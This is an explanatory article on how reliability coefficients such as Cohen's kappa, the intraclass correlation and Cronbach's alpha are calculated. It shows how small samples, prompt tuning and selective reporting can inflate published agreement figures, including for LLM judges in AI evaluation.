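# Detecting inflated or miscalculated reliability estimates in evaluation studies

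## What reliability coefficients measure and how they are calculated

Reliability is how consistently a measurement tells things apart when it is repeated by other raters or at another time. Researchers report it as a coefficient, usually between 0 and 1, where 1 means the repeated measurements match perfectly. The idea comes from early twentieth-century psychological testing, and medical researchers use it to check whether two clinicians give the same patient the same diagnosis. In AI evaluation, these coefficients describe how well graders agree on whether a model's answers are correct or unsafe, and how much a model's score changes when the same test is rerun.

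A published reliability coefficient can be higher than the data warrant. The study may have covered very few items, the ratings may hardly have varied, the raters may have known each other's scores, or the analyst may have used the wrong formula among several that share a name. To check a figure, a reader first has to know the coefficient's numerator and denominator.

### Real differences and error

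An observed score mixes a real value with some error. Reliability is the real part of the variation as a share of the whole:

reliability = real variance / (real variance + error variance)

Variance, the usual measure of spread, is roughly the average squared distance from the mean. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, give an invented example with X-ray measurements of how far one joint in the lower back bends in six patients. The true angles are 28, 20, 20, 22, 22 and 20 degrees. The readings are 28, 20, 24, 18, 26 and 16, so two are 4 degrees too high and two are 4 degrees too low. The true angles have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so the reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8) = 0.43, and more than half of the variance in the readings is error.

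In real studies nobody knows the true values, so researchers repeat the measurement and treat what the scores share as real and what differs between them as error. The coefficients below differ mostly in what they count as error. Because reliability is the ratio of real variance to real plus error variance, an instrument with unchanged errors gets a lower coefficient in a group of near-identical patients than in a varied one.

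A coefficient becomes easier to judge in the units of the original score. The standard error of measurement makes that conversion:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) with a reliability of 0.90, on which models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error is then about 1.6 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about 3.2 points either side of each model's score. Two models whose scores differ by less than that may swap places on a rerun, even with such a high reliability.

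### What gets repeated, and over what sample

Koo and Li separate three kinds of study by what changes between measurements. In an inter-rater study, two or more raters score the same items. In a test-retest study, researchers repeat a measurement on the same subjects under the same conditions. In a same-rater study, which medical papers call intra-rater, one rater scores the same items on two or more occasions.

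The sample size is the number of things that the coefficient compares, which may not be the number that a paper gives most prominently. Two raters who each label 200 chatbot responses produce 400 labels on a sample of 200. In a psychological test-retest study the sample is people, while in AI work it can be models. If a team runs a 1,000-question benchmark twice on eight models and correlates the two sets of total scores, the sample size is eight, however long the benchmark is. With so few points, the coefficient can be far from its long-run value by chance. If the team instead counts how many of the 1,000 questions get the same mark on both runs for one model, the sample size is 1,000, and the result applies only to that model.

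The rater can also be an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates another model's outputs, either by scoring them against a rubric (such as helpfulness from 1 to 5) or by picking the better of two answers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, describes automated evaluations, often graded by an LLM, as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. An LLM judge can disagree with other judges, with human raters, or with itself when it scores the same items again. Its agreement with itself is called self-consistency.

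A team can also repeat an AI evaluation in two ways. It can re-score the existing outputs, in which case any change comes from the judge, or have the model produce new outputs, which adds the model's own variation. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter classifies both as test-retest and notes that a single correlation between two occasions combines every source of change, so the coefficient alone does not show which source changed the scores.

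### Reliability and validity

Validity is whether a measurement captures the right thing. The standard example, which the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter also uses, is a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Its readings are perfectly reliable and always wrong. A measurement must be reliable to be valid, because a procedure that gives a new answer every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. But a reliable procedure may still be measuring the wrong thing.

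An LLM judge can be reliable but wrong if its errors are consistent. For example, a judge with position bias favours whichever answer comes first. It will repeat this error when retested, and a second judge with the same bias will agree with it. If the better answer comes first half the time, the bias does not show up in overall accuracy, since it helps as often as it hurts. Swapping the order of the two answers exposes the bias, because the judge then contradicts its earlier verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large comparison of LLM judges, found that high test-retest reliability often hid severe position bias.

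*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured a related gap by testing seven judges in four domains with minimal edits to the material being judged. Some edits changed the quality at issue, with human annotators establishing the direction of the change, and others changed only the register. In cases where the judges were already very stable, they scored 0.945 for holding steady when nothing relevant had changed but 0.319 for responding when something had. Reporting only the first score would have made them look excellent. The judges tended to notice when an edit broadened a claim but largely missed it when an edit made a claim firmer.

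### Agreement on labels

When raters sort items into categories, the simplest statistic is observed agreement, p_o, the share of items they label the same way. If two raters each mark 100 chatbot responses as safe or unsafe, p_o is the number of responses they mark the same way divided by 100.

| | Rater B: unsafe | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: unsafe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
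| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 45 = 90 responses, so p_o = 0.90. Many validations of LLM judges report only this raw agreement, and according to *Reliability without Validity*, the best-known benchmarks for judges use it as their headline figure.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. Chance agreement, p_e, is what two raters would reach if they kept their label frequencies but handed out the labels at random. Both raters call half the responses unsafe, so they would both say "unsafe" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both say "safe" on another 0.25. That makes p_e = 0.50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

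kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

The need for this correction is clearest when a rater gives every subject the same answer. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, describes an observer A who answers "yes" for 20 of 100 subjects and "no" for the rest. Observer C answers "no" every time without looking at any of the subjects. A and C agree on 80 subjects, but the agreement expected by chance is also 0.80, so kappa is 0. Observer B also agrees with A on 80 subjects but answers "yes" for 20, ten of them the same ones as A, and kappa for A and B is 0.37.

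Real tables are rarely as symmetrical as the one above. Bland gives a real example in which 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren reported whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. Sixty-one said yes both times and 25 said no both times, so p_o = 86/94 = 0.915. In total, 63 said yes on the questionnaire and 67 said yes in the interview, so chance agreement is (63/94 × 67/94) + (31/94 × 27/94) = 0.572, and kappa is again 0.80.

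The method extends to more than two categories by adding up one chance term per category. In *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) analysed diagnoses by two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who each sorted the same 149 Winnipeg patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to none. The neurologists agreed on 64 patients, or 43 percent. The four chance terms add up to 0.28, which gives a kappa of 0.21.

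Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative when raters agree less often than chance. It is lower than p_o unless agreement is perfect. Kappa also depends on the base rate, the share of items that truly belong to a category, so the same two raters can have different kappas on different sets of items. For ordered categories, such as a scale from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts ratings of 1 and 2 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced later, weights disagreements by how far apart the ratings are.

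Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Fleiss' kappa allows any fixed number of raters per item, who need not be the same people for every item. Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all ratings. The final formula is the same as Cohen's. Suppose three raters label four responses "safe" or "unsafe", and the responses receive 3, 0, 2 and 1 "unsafe" votes. All three rater pairs agree on the first two responses, and only one pair agrees on each of the other two, so observed agreement is (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 4 = 0.667. Six of the twelve votes are "unsafe", so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33.

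With more than two raters, "percent agreement" is ambiguous. In the example, it is 67 percent if one counts agreeing pairs of raters and 50 percent if one counts only items on which all raters agree. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2018) reports many coefficients for 30 patients whom six psychiatrists had diagnosed, including a percent agreement of 0.17 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Kappa cannot exceed pairwise agreement, so 0.17 must be the share of patients to whom all six psychiatrists gave the same diagnosis, about five of the 30.

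Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among the raters to the disagreement expected by chance. The analyst chooses how much weight each disagreement gets, so alpha can be used for labels, ordered categories and numbers. It works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings, so it is useful for datasets where each annotator saw only some of the items. For the table of 100 responses, alpha is 0.80, the same as kappa.

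### Agreement on numbers

For numerical scores many papers report Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation coefficient. With x for one rater's scores and y for the other's:

r = Σ(x − mean of x)(y − mean of y) / √[Σ(x − mean of x)² × Σ(y − mean of y)²]

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. It does not detect whether one rater is harsher than the other or uses a wider range of the scale. For example, suppose rater A gives five answers the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The numerator and denominator of r are both 10, so r = 1.00, although the raters never gave the same answer the same score.

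The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the ratio from the start of this section, with ratings in place of X-ray angles. It splits the variance of the ratings into real differences between items, differences between raters in their general level (one is harsher, another more generous), and a residual for everything else. It comes in a consistency form and an absolute-agreement form:

consistency ICC = items / (items + residual)

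absolute-agreement ICC = items / (items + raters + residual)

The only difference is whether a rater's general harshness counts as error. The table applies both to rater A's scores of 1 to 5.

| Rater B's scores | Pearson's r | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

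The right form depends on how the scores will be used. If the goal is only to rank items, and the same raters score all of them, differences in rater harshness cancel out. If a score of 7 has to mean the same thing whoever gave it, those differences count as error.

Both forms also come in a single-rating version, which is the reliability of one rater's score, and an average-rating version, which is the reliability of the mean of k raters' scores. The average-rating ICC is higher because averaging cancels part of the error. Its formula divides the error terms (the residual, plus the rater term for absolute agreement) by k.

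The classic reference, Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass Correlations* (1979), uses one set of scores, given by the same four judges to six targets, to show how much these choices matter.

| Target | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Judge's mean | 7.7 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.7 |

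The judges order the targets in much the same way, but Judge 1 scores about five points above Judge 2 on average. An analysis of variance, the standard method for dividing variation by source, gives mean squares of 11.24 between targets (BMS), 6.26 within targets (WMS), 32.49 between judges (JMS) and 1.02 for the residual (EMS). With n = 6 targets and k = 4 judges, the real variance between targets is (11.24 − 1.02) / 4 = 2.56, the variance between judges is (32.49 − 1.02) / 6 = 5.25, and the residual variance is 1.02. The single-rating consistency ICC is 2.56 / (2.56 + 1.02) = 0.71, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.56 / (2.56 + 5.25 + 1.02) = 0.29.

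Shrout and Fleiss label each form of the intraclass correlation with a pair of numbers, and later authors use A for absolute agreement and C for consistency. The formulas for all the forms, in terms of mean squares, are as follows.

| Form | Names | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, single rating | ICC(1,1) | (BMS − WMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)WMS) | 0.17 |
| Absolute agreement, single rating | ICC(2,1), ICC(A,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS + k(JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.29 |
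| Consistency, single rating | ICC(3,1), ICC(C,1) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (k − 1)EMS) | 0.71 |
| One-way, average rating | ICC(1,k) | (BMS − WMS) / BMS | 0.44 |
| Absolute agreement, average rating | ICC(2,k), ICC(A,k) | (BMS − EMS) / (BMS + (JMS − EMS)/n) | 0.62 |
| Consistency, average rating | ICC(3,k), ICC(C,k) | (BMS − EMS) / BMS | 0.91 |

The one-way form is for studies in which each target has its own set of raters, so a low score could reflect either a harsh rater or a weak target. The same 24 ratings give ICCs from 0.17 to 0.91 depending on the form, so an ICC reported without its form is almost uninterpretable. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all three single-rating forms. If they nearly coincide, the raters score at about the same level. If consistency is well above absolute agreement, as it is here, some raters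 score systematically higher than others, and the paper should report both values.

Textbooks also base the choice of intraclass correlation coefficient on whether the raters are random (a sample from a larger pool) or fixed (the only raters of interest). Many researchers confuse this distinction with the one between agreement and consistency. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark separate the two questions in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* and argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed.

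The gain from averaging follows a simple rule, the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average of k ratings = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

where r₁ is the reliability of one. For the four judges, 4 × 0.71 / (1 + 3 × 0.71) gives the 0.91 in the table. The rule explains how a long benchmark can rank models stably although each single question says little. In a simulation in the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter, one graded response had a reliability of about 0.09, and by the formula a hundred such responses reach about 0.91. But the higher figure belongs to the average. A project that has four judges in its reliability study and one judge for the remaining data should quote 0.71, since Koo and Li's rule is to match the form to how people will actually take the measurement.

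Cronbach's alpha measures how much the k items of a single test vary together. It equals k/(k − 1) × (1 − the sum of the item variances / the variance of the total score). It is identical to the average-rating consistency ICC (R Documentation, *Intraclass Correlations (ICC1, ICC2, ICC3 from Shrout and Fleiss)*), so averaging raises it in the same way.

### The words attached to the numbers

Papers often describe a coefficient with a label such as "almost perfect". For kappa, these labels usually come from Landis and Koch. Bland prefers a slightly adapted version by the statistician Douglas Altman, saying that "almost perfect" seems too good to be true. For the ICC, many authors follow Koo and Li.

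| Scale | Labels |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch, kappa | below 0 poor; 0–0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81–1.00 almost perfect |
| Altman, kappa | 0–0.20 poor; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 good; 0.81–1.00 very good |
| Koo and Li, ICC | below 0.5 poor; 0.5–0.75 moderate; 0.75–0.9 good; above 0.9 excellent |

These cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the two neurologists' agreement. The neurologists' kappa on the Winnipeg patients, 0.208 to three decimals, falls in the gap between the "slight" and "fair" ranges. In the table of 100 responses, kappa is 0.80, which is "substantial". If the raters had agreed on one more response, it would have been 0.82, which is "almost perfect". Psychological testing uses a threshold of 0.7 for acceptable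 reliability, which *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies to LLM judges.

Koo and Li base labels such as "good" and "excellent" on the 95 percent confidence interval rather than the estimate. For example, they would call an ICC of 0.932 with an interval from 0.879 to 0.965 "good to excellent". Bland's smoking data have a kappa of 0.80 with an interval from 0.67 to 0.93, which spans good to very good on Altman's scale.

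A label such as "almost perfect" also means little unless the study names the coefficient it describes. Ten Hove and colleagues calculated seven coefficients meant for numerical ratings on an artificial dataset in which four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.92, or from "slight" to "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale.

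## How small samples and selective reporting produce very high coefficients

In a small study, chance can put a coefficient far above or far below the true reliability, and the average estimate is slightly too low. Published figures become inflated when high coefficients are published more often than low ones, and small studies produce more of both extremes.

### Correlations from a few items

Suppose a team runs a benchmark twice on two models. The models score 61 and 74 on the first run and 70 and 71 on the second. The first-run scores lie 6.5 points either side of their mean and the second-run scores 0.5 points, so Pearson's r is:

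r = (2 × 6.5 × 0.5) / √(2 × 6.5² × 2 × 0.5²) = 6.5 / 6.5 = 1.00

The gap between the models shrank from 13 points to 1, but r is still perfect because a straight line passes through any two points. If the second-run scores had been 71 and 70, r would have been −1.00. With two models, r is always 1.00 or −1.00, unless they tie on either run, which makes the denominator zero and r undefined. The consistency ICC for the original four scores is only 0.15, because the change in the gap counts as error.

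With more than two items, r can take any value between −1 and 1, and the question is how often it comes out high by luck. Student (1908), in *Probable Error of a Correlation Coefficient*, studied this with the heights and left middle finger lengths of 3,000 criminals. (Student was the pen name of William Gosset, a statistician at the Guinness brewery.) He drew 750 samples of four men. To see what happens when there is no correlation at all, he paired the heights in one sample with the finger lengths in the next. From the results he guessed a formula. If the true correlation is zero, the probability of each value of r is proportional to:

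(1 − r²)^((n − 4)/2)

Here n is the number of items. The guess was correct for normally distributed scores. *Bayesian Graph Selection Consistency Under Model Misspecification* (2019) gives the exact version, in which the multiplying constant is Γ((n − 1)/2) / (Γ((n − 2)/2) × √π).

At n = 3 the exponent is negative, so values near −1 and 1 are the most likely. At n = 4 it is zero and every value is equally likely, so r exceeds 0.9 in 0.1/2 = 5 percent of samples. From n = 5 the exponent is positive, and values increasingly cluster around zero as n grows.

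| Items | Chance of r above 0.90 | Chance of r above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

These chances assume that the two sets of scores are unrelated, which is rarely true of a test and its retest. The likelier problem is that a mediocre reliability looks excellent. If the true correlation is 0.7, r exceeds 0.9 in roughly one sample in five with five items and one in ten with eight. Samples this small are realistic for AI studies that correlate the scores of a handful of models.

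A confidence interval makes the uncertainty visible. The ordinary standard error of r is (1 − r²)/√(n − 1). For r = 0.95 with five items it is 0.049, which gives an interval from 0.85 to 1.05, and a correlation of 1.05 is impossible. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, warned that in samples of less than 100, significance tests that use this standard error are "often very deceptive". The standard remedy, which carries Fisher's name, converts r to a scale with no upper limit, builds the interval there and converts it back:

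1. z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(1.95/0.05) = 1.83
2. The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3) = 1/√2 = 0.71
3. The interval for z is 1.83 ± 1.96 × 0.71, or 0.45 to 3.22
4. Converted back with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), the interval is 0.42 to 0.997

An r of 0.95 from five items is compatible with any reliability from poor to nearly perfect. With eight items the interval is 0.74 to 0.99, and with 50 it is 0.91 to 0.97. The method needs at least four items, and it fails when r is exactly 1, because z is then infinite.

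A very high r can be informative even in a small sample. With five items, a correlation of 0.995, which a paper would print as 1.00, has a 95% confidence interval that starts at 0.92. But this holds only if the scores are roughly normal and the result wasn't picked from several. One model that scores far from the rest can produce a high r on its own.

The ICC can also be high by chance, though less often than r. With two ratings per item, a one-way ICC above 0.9 requires the between-item mean square to be more than 19 times the within-item mean square (1.9/0.1). If the true ICC is zero, that happens in 2 percent of samples of three items, whereas r exceeds 0.9 in 14 percent. An ICC of 0.90 from eight items with two ratings each still has a wide 95 percent interval, from 0.62 to 0.98, which runs from moderate to excellent on Koo and Li's scale.

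### Perfect agreement on a short list of items

If an LLM judge and a human assign the same label to 90 percent of responses in the long run, the chance that they agree on all of ten independent responses is 0.9^10 = 0.35, so more than a third of such studies would report 100 percent agreement. The chance falls to 12 percent with 20 responses and 0.5 percent with 50.

A reader can also work backwards from a reported 100 percent. The question is how high the true disagreement rate d could be before a clean result became implausible. Setting the chance of no disagreements, (1 − d)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for d gives a 95 percent upper bound:

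d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 items, d = 1 − 0.05^(0.05) = 0.14. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 0.15.

| Items, all agreeing | Upper bound on disagreement | Lowest kappa this allows if the labels split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 20 | 14% | 0.72 |
| 50 | 6% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 300 | 1% | 0.98 |

The last column assumes a chance agreement of 0.50. If 20 evenly split items give a kappa of 1.00, the true kappa could therefore still be as low as about 0.72, well short of "almost perfect". Less even splits lower this bound, and kappa is undefined if both raters give every item the same label.

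Many papers calculate their intervals with a bootstrap, which fails when the raters agree on every item. The bootstrap treats the observed items as the whole population. It draws a new sample of the same size from them, with replacement, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this a thousand times or more and reports the range of the middle 95 percent of results. If the raters agreed on all 20 items, every new sample also consists of 20 agreements, so every recalculated value is 1. The interval then runs from 1 to 1, as if a study of 20 items had no uncertainty.

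The usual standard error for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in the same way, because it is zero when p = 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this happening on a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, where intervals for some models shrink to nothing and others extend past 100 percent. Several other methods give sensible answers. These are the two-sided 95 percent intervals for 20 agreements out of 20:

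| Method | Interval for agreement |
|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson interval | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Clopper–Pearson interval | 0.83 to 1.00 |
| Bayesian interval, all agreement rates equally likely beforehand | 0.84 to 1.00 |
| Bootstrap after adding one agreement and one disagreement | 0.86 to 1.00 |

When a sample shows perfect agreement, every resample gives a coefficient of 1. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes a method that adds disagreement to the sample before resampling, so the coefficients no longer all equal 1. In Anglin's simulations, this method held its 95 percent coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) at every sample size and accuracy shown. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval because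 Clopper–Pearson tends to be wider than necessary.

The ordinary bootstrap is also too optimistic when agreement is high but not perfect. If two raters agree on 29 of 30 items, the bootstrap interval is 0.90 to 1.00, while the Wilson interval is 0.83 to 0.99. In tests on binary data in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), nominal 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69 percent of the time with 15 items, 80 percent with 30 and 88 percent with 50. Wilson intervals contained it 95 to 96 percent of the time at all three sizes.

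These bounds assume that the items are independent. If 100 responses come from ten conversations of ten responses each, a judge that misreads one response in a conversation may misread others in it. Anglin accounts for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation within clusters. With ρ = 0.1 the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 responses provide about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the upper bound on disagreement rises from 3 percent to 5.5 percent. When agreement is perfect, the data contain no errors from which to estimate ρ, so the analyst must take its value from elsewhere.

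### Small samples do not raise the average

Across all the studies that teams run, the average observed agreement is correct at any sample size, and the average r and ICC are too low. Small samples therefore don't inflate reliability on average, though people who have seen many implausible coefficients from tiny studies often conclude that they do.

Student's samples from measurements of 3,000 criminals showed that small samples underestimate a correlation on average. The correlation between height and finger length was 0.66 in the full set, but the average r was 0.56 in samples of four and 0.61 in samples of eight, reaching 0.66 only in samples of thirty. Most small samples can still overestimate the correlation, as his two-point case shows. If the true correlation is 0.66, 73 percent of two-point samples give r = +1 and 27 percent give r = −1, for an average of 0.46. Because r cannot exceed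 1, the high results miss the true value by only 0.34, while the low ones miss it by 1.66.

Marangoz (2026), in *How many athletes are enough?*, measured the same effect for the ICC in a simulation, where the true value is known. He generated pairs of vertical jump heights with a mean of 35 cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm. The true ICC was 0.60, 0.80 or 0.90, and the number of athletes ranged from 8 to 100. For each combination he created 2,000 datasets, calculated the single-rating absolute-agreement ICC, and checked whether it fell into the right category on Koo and Li's scale.

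| Athletes | Average ICC when the truth is 0.80 | Wrong category, true ICC 0.60 | Wrong category, true ICC 0.80 | Wrong category, true ICC 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.750 | 58% | 53% | 49% |
| 15 | 0.777 | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.788 | 31% | 27% | 51% |
| 50 | 0.793 | 19% | 20% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.798 | 7% | 10% | 50% |

With eight athletes, the average estimate was 0.05 too low, and the verbal label was wrong in about half of the samples. The last column stays near 50 percent at every sample size because the true ICC of 0.90 is on the border between "good" and "excellent". The confidence intervals worked well even with eight athletes, containing the true ICC 96 percent of the time. An author who reports only "excellent" from a small study may well be wrong, so reporting the interval is more accurate because it shows readers how uncertain the estimate is.

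Marangoz also examined the minimal detectable change, the smallest change in one athlete's score that exceeds measurement noise with 95 percent confidence. Estimates of it were typically off by 26 percent of the true value with eight athletes and 13 percent with 30. He suggests about 30 athletes as a practical minimum. His model assumes two trials per athlete and normally distributed errors, so that minimum may not apply to three or more runs, or to scores that cluster at the top of a scale.

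Warneke, Keiner and colleagues (2025) make a stricter recommendation in *The Impact of Sample Size on Reliability Metrics Stability*, based on strength tests of up to 430 competitive athletes. They started with five athletes at random and recalculated the ICC each time they added another, and they describe the estimates as unstable below 150 athletes. They judged this from plots, without a fixed tolerance, and 150 looks too strict as a minimum for every purpose. Their ankle test with 114 athletes gave an ICC of 0.94 (interval 0.92 to 0.96), which is precise enough for most uses. As Marangoz points out, resampling real data also cannot reveal bias, because nobody knows the athletes' true ICC.

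### How selection turns scatter into inflation

Suppose the true ICC between two raters is 0.80 and several teams each measure it on their own set of eight items. With normally distributed scores, the consistency ICC is 0.90 or higher in 17 percent of such studies. If journals or teams publish only values of at least 0.90, every published figure is at least 0.10 too high, even though each team calculated its ICC correctly. With five teams, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one reaches 0.90. If each team uses 30 items instead, a single study reaches 0.90 only 2 percent of the time, and the chance that at least one of five does is about 12 percent.

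Confidence intervals do not correct for selective reporting, because they are calculated as if every result had the same chance of being reported. When only the studies that cleared a threshold are reported, their intervals are centred too high on average.

Selection also happens within a single study, for example when a team removes items on which the raters disagreed. If two raters each label half of 50 responses safe and half unsafe, and disagree on eight, observed agreement is 42/50 = 0.84 and kappa is 0.68. If the team then decides that six of the eight were ambiguous and drops them, agreement on the remaining 44 items is 0.95 and kappa is 0.91, so the description of kappa changes from "substantial" to "almost perfect". Removing ambiguous items can be reasonable if the team sets the rule before looking at the ratings and applies it to all items, including those on which the raters agreed.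 But the new kappa then describes only unambiguous items, and a judge that has to label ambiguous responses in use will do worse.

Dropping raters has a similar effect. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, the single-rating absolute-agreement ICC for all four judges is 0.29. Keeping only Judges 1 and 4, whose averages are close, raises it to 0.65. For the consistency form, the best pair is Judges 2 and 3, which raises the ICC from 0.71 to 0.89. Four judges form six possible pairs, so an analyst who checks every pair and reports the best has had six chances to get a high coefficient. A team may have a sound reason to exclude a rater, such as a misunderstanding of the instructions, but readers can judge the exclusion only if the paper reports the original number of raters and the coefficient with all of them included.

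Training rounds can also inflate agreement, though less obviously. Raters often label a batch, discuss their disagreements and label another, and the team moves on to the main task once agreement passes a threshold. Suppose the raters truly agree on 85 percent of items and the training does nothing. Each round has 20 new items, and the team stops when the raters agree on at least 18. The raters have a 40 percent chance of passing any one round and an 87 percent chance of passing within four. If the paper reports only the last round, it shows agreement of 90 percent or more, and the reader can't tell whether the raters improved or got lucky. Training often does help, and in that case the early rounds aren't the right ones to report either. The fair figure is agreement on a new batch that the raters label after training and that plays no part in the decision to stop.

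In AI evaluation, the most relevant source of inflated coefficients is tuning an LLM judge's prompt. A team collects human labels for some responses, tries different wordings of the judge's instructions and keeps the one that agrees best with the humans. It then reports that agreement as the judge's reliability. The figure tends to be too high because the chosen prompt did well partly by chance on those particular items.

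Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on 50 responses, each prompt truly agrees with humans 80 percent of the time, and the prompts' errors are independent. Each prompt's measured agreement rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 5.7 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will on average show about 90 percent agreement. With an even split of labels, its reported kappa would be about 0.80, although its true kappa is 0.60. With 500 responses, the best prompt would show only about 83 percent agreement.

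In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because different prompts for the same model tend to produce the same mistakes, so the best of 20 nearly identical judges is unlikely to score much higher than the rest by chance. The inflation can be larger if the team also tried several judge models, rubrics or scoring scales, because these differ more. It is worst when the prompt contains labelled examples taken from the test items, since the judge is then given some of the answers.

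The solution is to divide the labelled responses, tune the prompt on one part, fix it, and report agreement on the unused part. Anglin, writing about text classifiers, recommends splitting at the highest level of grouping, so that no person's texts appear in both parts, because a classifier can otherwise benefit from quirks that will not recur in new people. For an LLM judge, the equivalent is to keep all responses to the same question, or all turns of the same conversation, in the same part. Anglin makes an exception for a classifier that will only ever process the collection the labelled texts came from, since the same quirks will recur there. Even then, agreement on the items used for tuning overstates agreement on the unlabelled rest.

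Holding out data for testing makes the reliability estimate less precise. If a team has 100 labelled responses and tunes on half of them, perfect agreement on the other half bounds disagreement at 6 percent, whereas perfect agreement on all 100 would give a bound of 3 percent. The 6 percent bound is correct because the other ignores the tuning. A team that checks the held-out set after every prompt change, and keeps changing the prompt until agreement is high, has tuned on that set as well.

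### The excess of alphas at .70

The clearest evidence that selection affects published reliability on a large scale comes from psychology. Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025), in *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, examined whether reported values of Cronbach's alpha pile up at the usual minimum of .70 and at two higher conventional thresholds, .80 and .90. They extracted values from three collections:

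| Collection | Alpha values | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|
| Journals of the American Psychological Association | over 30,000 | over 74,000 articles |
| Journals of industrial and organisational psychology | over 89,000 | over 14,000 articles |
| PsycTests, a database of psychological measures published since 1894 | over 67,000 | over 60,000 measures |

Alpha has no mathematical threshold at .70, so without selection the number of reported values should change smoothly around that value. Hussey and colleagues found robust evidence of an excess at .70 and conclude that justifiable measurement practices cannot explain it.

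An excess of reported alphas at the .70 threshold could come from publication bias, in which studies with a lower alpha are less likely to appear, or from α-hacking, which means fitting the measure to the sample at hand. For example, statistical software commonly lists what alpha would be if the researcher deleted each question in turn. Deleting the weakest question raises alpha in that sample, but part of the gain is due to chance and disappears in the next sample. Since either cause would produce an excess, the excess does not show which of them affected a given paper. It also does not make any single alpha of .70 suspect, because many questionnaires have an alpha close to that value.

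The finding is a reason for caution about coefficients just above a conventional cut-off, including the 0.7 that some researchers now apply to LLM judges. The three collections cover only psychology, so we cannot tell from them whether AI evaluations have a similar excess. Hussey and colleagues suggest more transparency, standardised protocols and preregistration, in which researchers register their measurement plan before they collect data. For an LLM judge, the plan would state the items, the raters, the coefficient and the rules for excluding data.

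### How many items a study needs

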